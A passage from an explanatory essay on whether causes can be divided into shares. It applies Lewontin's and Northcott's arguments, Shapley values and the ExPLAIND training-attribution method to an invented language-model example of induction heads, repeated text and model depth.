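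Language models contain both kinds of case. Leaving aside the normalising step, the direct contributions of attention heads to a logit add up. If one head adds 3 to the logit of B and another adds 1, the heads are like two bricklayers, but this comparison may fail if the second head's contribution depends on the first. The repeated text and the second layer in the invented example are like bricks and mortar.

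### Shares of variance

A common response is to ask what accounts for the differences within a population, rather than asking about a single case. Biologists do this with a statistical technique called the *analysis of variance*. Northcott explains it with three strains of corn and three fertilisers. The strains grow to 115, 110 and 105 cm when averaged over the fertilisers, and the fertilisers produce heights of 140, 110 and 80 cm when averaged over the strains. For each factor, the technique squares each average's distance from the overall average of 110 cm, adds up the squares and, in this example, multiplies the sum by 3. This gives 150 for the strains and 5,400 for the fertilisers, so fertiliser accounts for about 97% of the variation.

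Lewontin objects to interpreting such a figure as a share of causation. He writes the technique as an equation for one individual:

Y − m = (G − m) + (E − m) + GE + e

Here Y is the individual's measurement, m the population average, G the average for individuals with the same genes, and E the average for individuals in the same environment. GE is whatever the two averages together don't account for, and e is random error.

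We can apply the equation to the best model in the invented example, with text in place of genes and layers in place of environment. If all four kinds of model are equally common, the overall average is 0.325, the average with repeated text is 0.55, and the average with two layers is 0.50. So

0.90 − 0.325 = 0.225 + 0.175 + 0.175

where the last number is the interaction. Lewontin points out that the two sides of this equation are equal by definition, because GE and e absorb everything that is left over. The fact that the terms add up is therefore no evidence that they correspond to separate causes.

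The averages also depend on how common each kind of model is in the population. In the next table, only these proportions change, and the four success rates stay the same.

| Population of models | Repeated text | Second layer | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half have repeated text, half have two layers | 45% | 27% | 27% |
| Half have repeated text, 90% have two layers | 86% | 7% | 7% |
| 90% have repeated text, half have two layers | 14% | 77% | 9% |

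The text's share of the variance ranges from 14% to 86%, although its effect on any given kind of model is the same in every row.

Lewontin shows that giving everyone the same value of a factor can increase the variation, so a factor's share is not the amount of variation that would disappear if everyone had the same value. In the evenly mixed population, the variance in success is 0.112. If all the models had two layers, it would be 0.160, because repeated text makes the most difference to two-layer models.

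Lewontin allows one exception, when the causes add. In Northcott's corn example, switching from the worst fertiliser to the best adds 60 cm to every strain, so researchers can estimate that effect from any mixture of strains. Even then, fertiliser's share of the variance depends on which fertilisers farmers use and how often. Scientists often assume that causes add because it seems the simplest hypothesis, which Lewontin calls a prejudice. He also notes that studies of a narrow range of conditions usually underestimate how much causes interact over the full range.

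In his view, scientists should study the *norm of reaction*, a table of the outcome for every combination of genes and environment. The table of four success rates is a small norm of reaction. A developer can use it to look up what each change would do to each kind of model, which no set of percentages can show.

### Strength relative to a contrast

Northcott agrees that the analysis of variance is a bad measure of causal strength but rejects Sober's conclusion that different sciences need different notions of it. In Northcott (2008), *Weighted Explanations in History*, he defines the strength of a cause C for an effect E as

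E(C₁ & W) − E(C₀ & W)

where C₁ is the actual state of the cause, C₀ is the alternative we compare it with, and W is the background, which stays the same. For an event that either happens or doesn't, E is its probability. In physics, this definition gives gravity's ordinary contribution to the acceleration. In the invented example, it gives repeated text a strength of 0.80 in a two-layer model and 0.10 in a one-layer model.

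Northcott applies this measure to a case with three interacting causes, using made-up figures. Suppose that mass unemployment, Hitler's charisma and widespread anti-Semitism together gave a Nazi government a probability of 0.8. Without unemployment the probability would have been 0.1, without charisma 0.2, and without anti-Semitism 0.3. Each cause's strength is the drop in probability without it, so the strengths are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. They add up to 1.8, which is more than any probability can be, but Northcott thinks we should expect this when causes reinforce one another, because each can be responsible for most of the same effect.

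Strengths can also add up to less than the total. If either of two attention heads can copy B on its own, removing one changes nothing while the other is working, so each has a strength of zero.

On this definition, a cause has no single strength, because the number can change with the background or the alternative. Northcott denies that this makes strength subjective. A compass bearing also depends on where we measure it from, but it is objective once we specify the place. People's interests determine which alternative to consider, but the strength relative to that alternative is a matter of fact.

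The choice of alternative can reverse a ranking. Compared with text that has no repetition, highly repetitive text has a strength of 0.80 in a two-layer model, which is more than the second layer's 0.70. But if moderately repetitive text would have given a two-layer model a success rate of 0.70, highly repetitive text has a strength of only 0.20 compared with that text, and the second layer seems much more important. The claim that the data matter more than the architecture is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the alternative to each.

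Northcott's definition answers the objection that interacting causes cannot have meaningful strengths. But it doesn't divide a single result into shares, so Lewontin's point about the wall still holds. The wall would not exist if either the bricklayer or the man who mixed the mortar had been absent, so each has the maximum strength, but there is still no fact about what percentage of the wall each of them built.

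Even ranking two interacting causes by strength can be misleading. Repeated text scores 0.80 and the second layer 0.70 only because repeated text alone gives a slightly better result (0.20) than a second layer alone (0.10). How we rank the causes of a two-layer model's success therefore depends on how well a one-layer model would have done.

### Dividing the gain by averaging

Dividing the whole gain among the factors requires a rule for splitting the part they produce only together. The best-known rule is the *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory and divides a team's winnings among its players. Zhang and colleagues describe how researchers have adapted it to score words in a prompt, training examples and neurons. This method involves adding a factor to every possible combination of the others, measuring how much the output changes, and averaging the results.

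With two factors, this means adding them in both possible orders:

| Order | Added by repeated text | Added by second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Text first | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 | 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 |
| Layer first | 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 | 0.10 − 0.10 = 0 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The averages add up to 0.80, the whole gain, so the text's share is 56% and the layer's is 44%.

Repeated text adds 0.10 on its own, the layer adds nothing on its own, and the remaining 0.70 of the gain requires both. The Shapley value splits this 0.70 equally, which gives the text 0.10 + 0.35 = 0.45 and the layer 0.35. This equal split is an assumption of the rule, and nothing in the experiments supports it over any other. It comes from giving the same weight to both orders of adding the factors. Neither order describes what happened, because the network had both its layers before training began and its text was repetitive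 throughout.

The rule also requires the shares to add up to the whole gain, so no part of the gain can be assigned to the two factors jointly. The shares are measured against a baseline, here one layer and no repetition, so they depend on a choice of contrast, as strengths do.

Replacing repeated text with unrepetitive text would change success by 0.10 in a one-layer model and by 0.80 in a two-layer model, so the Shapley value of 0.45 is not the size of the effect in either. The Shapley value can be a reasonable way to divide a payment among people who supplied training data, where the aim is to treat them evenly, but it is the wrong measure of what would happen if a developer changed the data.

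Computing the weights exactly also takes too long when there are many factors. A set of n training examples has 2ⁿ possible subsets, and in principle each subset requires training a separate model. Researchers therefore use approximations, which add errors.

### Two links on one path

To include the model's internals in the example, suppose the researchers ablate the induction heads in the two-layer model trained on repeated text, and success falls from 0.90 to 0.20. By Northcott's definition, the heads have a strength of 0.70. Someone might then report that repeated text contributed 0.45, the second layer 0.35 and the induction heads 0.70.

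These numbers add up to 1.50 again, this time because the induction heads lie on the path from the text and the layer to the output. The text and the layer already account for the whole gain of 0.80, and they produced most of it through the heads. Giving the heads a separate share therefore counts the same effect twice.

Northcott supposes, again with made-up numbers, that two causes lie on one path. American funding of Osama bin Laden's network in the 1980s raised the probability of a major terrorist attack on the United States from 0.1 to 0.7, and the later formation of a terrorist cell in Germany did the same. Both causes have a strength of 0.6, even if the funding helped create the cell. Northcott concludes that a cause is not more important just because it comes earlier on the path. For the same reason, training text does not matter more than an induction head just because it helped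 form the head.

Assigning all the weight to the earliest cause can also hide later ones. Lewontin describes a possible path from a person's metabolism to their skin colour, then to discrimination by employers, and then to a lower income. An analysis of variance would show "economic success" as heritable and omit the employers' discrimination.

The Shapley value avoids counting the effect twice, but only by making the shares depend on how many links we list. Suppose we add the induction heads as a third factor that researchers can either leave alone or ablate. The 0.70 now requires three things, so each of them receives a third of it:

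- repeated text: 0.10 + 0.233 = 0.333
- second layer: 0.233
- induction heads: 0.233

These shares add up to 0.80, as they should. If ablating the previous-token heads also lowers success to 0.20, we can list the heads as a fourth factor, and the text's share then falls to 0.275. It was 0.45 when we listed only the text and the layer, and the models haven't changed. Describing the mechanism in enough detail could shrink the text's share to little more than 0.10.

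It is better to ask separately how much difference the training text makes and how much of that difference the induction heads carry. In a two-layer model, the text makes a difference of 0.80. Models trained without repetition only guess, so their heads contribute nothing. Ablation returns the heads to that level, so the heads carry 0.70 of the 0.80, and the other 0.10 arrives by another route. This divides one effect between routes instead of treating the heads and the text as competing causes.

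### An exact sum over a training run

The methods above compare different models. *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead splits up a single model's prediction according to how training produced it. Of the methods covered here, ExPLAIND (Exact Path-Level Attribution Integrating Network and Data) comes closest to one calculation that includes both training data and parts of the network.

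The idea is easiest to follow for the simplest kind of training. At step s, the optimiser moves each parameter i by −η times the sum of the gradients g(k, s, i) of the loss on the examples k in the batch. If a(s, i) is the average slope of the model's output with respect to that parameter along the step, the output changes by a(s, i) times the parameter's movement, added up over all the parameters. Adding up the steps gives

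final output = initial output − Σ η a(s, i) g(k, s, i)

where the sum runs over every step s, parameter i and example k. Each term belongs to one example's effect on one parameter at one step. The result is exact because a(s, i) is the average slope over the whole step. The slope at the start of the step would give only an approximation.

Bell and colleagues derived an exact formula for simpler training in 2023, and Eichin and colleagues extended it to AdamW, a widely used optimiser. AdamW shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, and this weight decay adds terms to the sum that don't belong to any training example. AdamW also averages gradients over recent steps, so an example continues to move the parameters for a while after its batch.

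Summing the terms over all steps and parameters gives a score for each example, and summing them over all examples and all the parameters in a layer gives a score for that layer. Researchers can also apply the method to the difference between two logits, such as those of B and C, or to an activation inside the network.

Architecture has no score of its own, because a layer's score is the sum of the contributions from changes to its parameters. The same layers could have very different scores in two different models. The scores don't show whether the model could have made the prediction without a second attention layer, because no term in the sum describes a network without that layer.

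Eichin and colleagues checked the formula on two image classifiers and a small transformer that did arithmetic. They had to approximate each average slope by evaluating the slope at several points along the step. With 100 points, the sum reproduced every classification the three models made, but with 10 points it matched only 75% of the transformer's answers.

They also tested the parameter scores by setting the lowest-scoring parameters in an image classifier to zero. With 70% to 99% of the parameters removed, the classifier was about as accurate as one pruned by a standard method that retrains the network during pruning, and its outputs stayed closer to the original's. This test is an intervention and good evidence that the scores identify parameters the finished model needs.

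### Case studies with ExPLAIND

The first case study concerns *grokking*, in which a model memorises its training examples and only much later starts to answer new ones correctly. Eichin and colleagues trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. It answered nearly all the training questions correctly by about step 800 but did not answer all the test questions correctly until step 1,939.

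The scores suggested that the output layer did most of the memorising. The middle layers then developed a more general way of representing the numbers, and finally the input and output layers adjusted to it. This last adjustment is the new part of the account, since earlier researchers had described the final phase as weight decay removing what the model had memorised.

Eichin and colleagues tested this account by copying the attention layer and the first of the MLP's two layers from the finished model into new models whose other parameters were random. The new models learned to answer unseen questions within 200 steps and skipped the usual memorising phase. Copying the attention layer alone had the same effect. This is strong evidence that the middle layers were enough to make the rest of the network learn quickly. But the evidence comes from transplanting the layers, which the researchers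 could have done without calculating any scores. They used the scores to choose which layers to transplant.

The second case study applies the method to EuroLLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter language model. A full table of scores for a model this size would be far too large to store. Eichin and colleagues used 37 checkpoints from its training and did not need the original data. At each checkpoint, they trained for one step on a new batch of text with the same mix of languages, then split the resulting change in loss among the layers. The scores reproduced these changes with an error below 0.01%. In early checkpoints, most of the improvement came from changes to the MLPs, and after about step 60,000 the attention layers became more important.

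The training steps were simulated, so the scores describe what one more batch would have done at each checkpoint, not what the actual training text did between checkpoints. They support a claim about which layers were ready to improve at different times, but they can't show which documents EuroLLM learned from or whether different text would have changed how it developed.

### Whether an exact sum is a causal explanation

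An exact sum over examples doesn't settle what each example caused, as a case small enough to calculate by hand shows. Suppose a model has one parameter θ, which is also its output and starts at 0. The model trains on two identical examples in turn, each with a target output of 1, and each step moves θ halfway towards 1.

1. The first example moves θ from 0 to 0.5.
2. The second moves it from 0.5 to 0.75.

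ExPLAIND's formula gives the first example 0.5 and the second 0.25, which add up to the final output of 0.75. But if we retrain without the first example, the second example moves θ from 0 to 0.5, so the output falls by only 0.25, half the first example's score. Leaving out the second example instead also lowers the output by 0.25.

The score for the first example accurately measures how far it moved the output at the time. Without that example, however, the second would have had a larger error to correct and would have moved the output further. In a large network, removing an example changes the parameters at every later step, which changes the gradients of every later example. The sum uses the gradients from the actual training run, so it leaves out these changes.

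AdamW adds a further difficulty because it divides each gradient by a running measure of the size of recent gradients, which depends on other examples. An example's score therefore partly reflects which examples appeared near it in training. The formula is still exact, but its terms are not separate contributions from individual examples.

MAGIC, the data-attribution method described earlier, does follow the effect of a small change through all the later steps. In the two-example case, it would give each example a score of 0.25, which is the correct effect of removing either one. Its scores don't add up to 0.75, but the method whose scores do add up gets the effect of removing an example wrong.

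Eichin and colleagues state that ExPLAIND "is not designed to provide causal explanations" and warn against treating its scores as direct causal claims. They also tested its scores for training examples by retraining, using the linear datamodelling score (LDS). For a classifier of cats and dogs, retrained on random halves of its data, ExPLAIND had an LDS of 0.06, while TRAK and a simpler gradient method called TracIn both had 0.05, all little better than chance.

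They also retrained a classifier of handwritten digits on 1,000 random subsets of its data, using subsets of several sizes. ExPLAIND did about as well as TracIn. TRAK did better than both, except when only a tiny fraction of the data was missing, when ExPLAIND did best.

Eichin and colleagues point out that the LDS concerns the average training run, while their scores describe one specific run. This can explain part of the poor result, because differences between runs hide small effects. But the score is still twice the effect of removal in the two-example case, which has no randomness.

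ExPLAIND shows which updates, in which layers and from which examples, took a model from its starting point to its final prediction. This is closer to a history than to a set of counterfactuals, but it is useful because it can suggest what to test, as it did for grokking. Its limitation is that, as in Lewontin's equation, the terms add up perfectly whatever the causes are.

### One form for several kinds of score

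Zhang and colleagues argue that researchers should treat three kinds of attribution as versions of one problem. *Feature attribution* scores parts of the input, *data attribution* scores training examples, and *component attribution* scores parts of the network. In each case, researchers want a function that scores the factors behind a given output, and they mostly get it by changing a factor, calculating a gradient, or fitting a linear approximation.

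Blanking out part of an image, retraining without a document and patching an attention head are similar in that they all involve comparing an output with and without something. Researchers have also fitted the same kind of linear formula to the presence or absence of words in a prompt, documents in a training set and components in a network.

Zhang and colleagues think that separate communities have been solving the same problems under different names. A shared framework could help them exchange methods. For example, researchers already use second derivatives to score inputs and training examples but have hardly tried them on components. The framework could also help with problems that all three kinds of method have, such as heavy computation, scores that change with the random seed, and tests that rank the methods differently.

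Earlier work also provides a successful precedent by showing that eight feature attribution methods all approximate a model's behaviour near one input and differ only in their definitions of nearness and measures of error. This is part of why they can give different explanations of the same prediction. Zhang and colleagues hypothesise that something similar may hold for attribution to data and components. They also accept the opposing view that the three fields have different aims and have benefited from developing separately.

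The argument is convincing as a proposal about how to organise research, but a common mathematical form doesn't make the scores comparable. Consider the datamodel formula again,

output = b + c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + …

where each s now records the presence or absence of any kind of factor. For documents, finding the coefficients requires training new models, whose parameters can all differ from the original's. For attention heads, it requires ablating parts of one finished model while its parameters stay the same. For words in the prompt, it requires changing the prompt and leaving the model alone. The three experiments change different things and hold different things fixed.

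Suppose that a group of documents and an induction head both have a coefficient of 0.3 for the probability of B. The equal coefficients don't necessarily mean that the two made separate, equal contributions, because the documents may have raised the probability by strengthening that very head. In that case, both coefficients measure the same 0.3. Expressing both scores as probabilities doesn't prevent this overlap.

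The formula also assumes that the effects add. Zhang and colleagues note that one method for scoring components estimates the effect of removing several together by adding their separate scores, which ignores how they depend on one another. If the formula were fitted to the four kinds of model, all equally common, it would give repeated text a coefficient of 0.45 and the second layer 0.35, the same as their Shapley values. But it would predict a success rate of 0.725 for the best model, whose actual rate is 0.90, and −0.075 for the worst. The coefficients alone also don't show that the second layer does nothing without repeated text.
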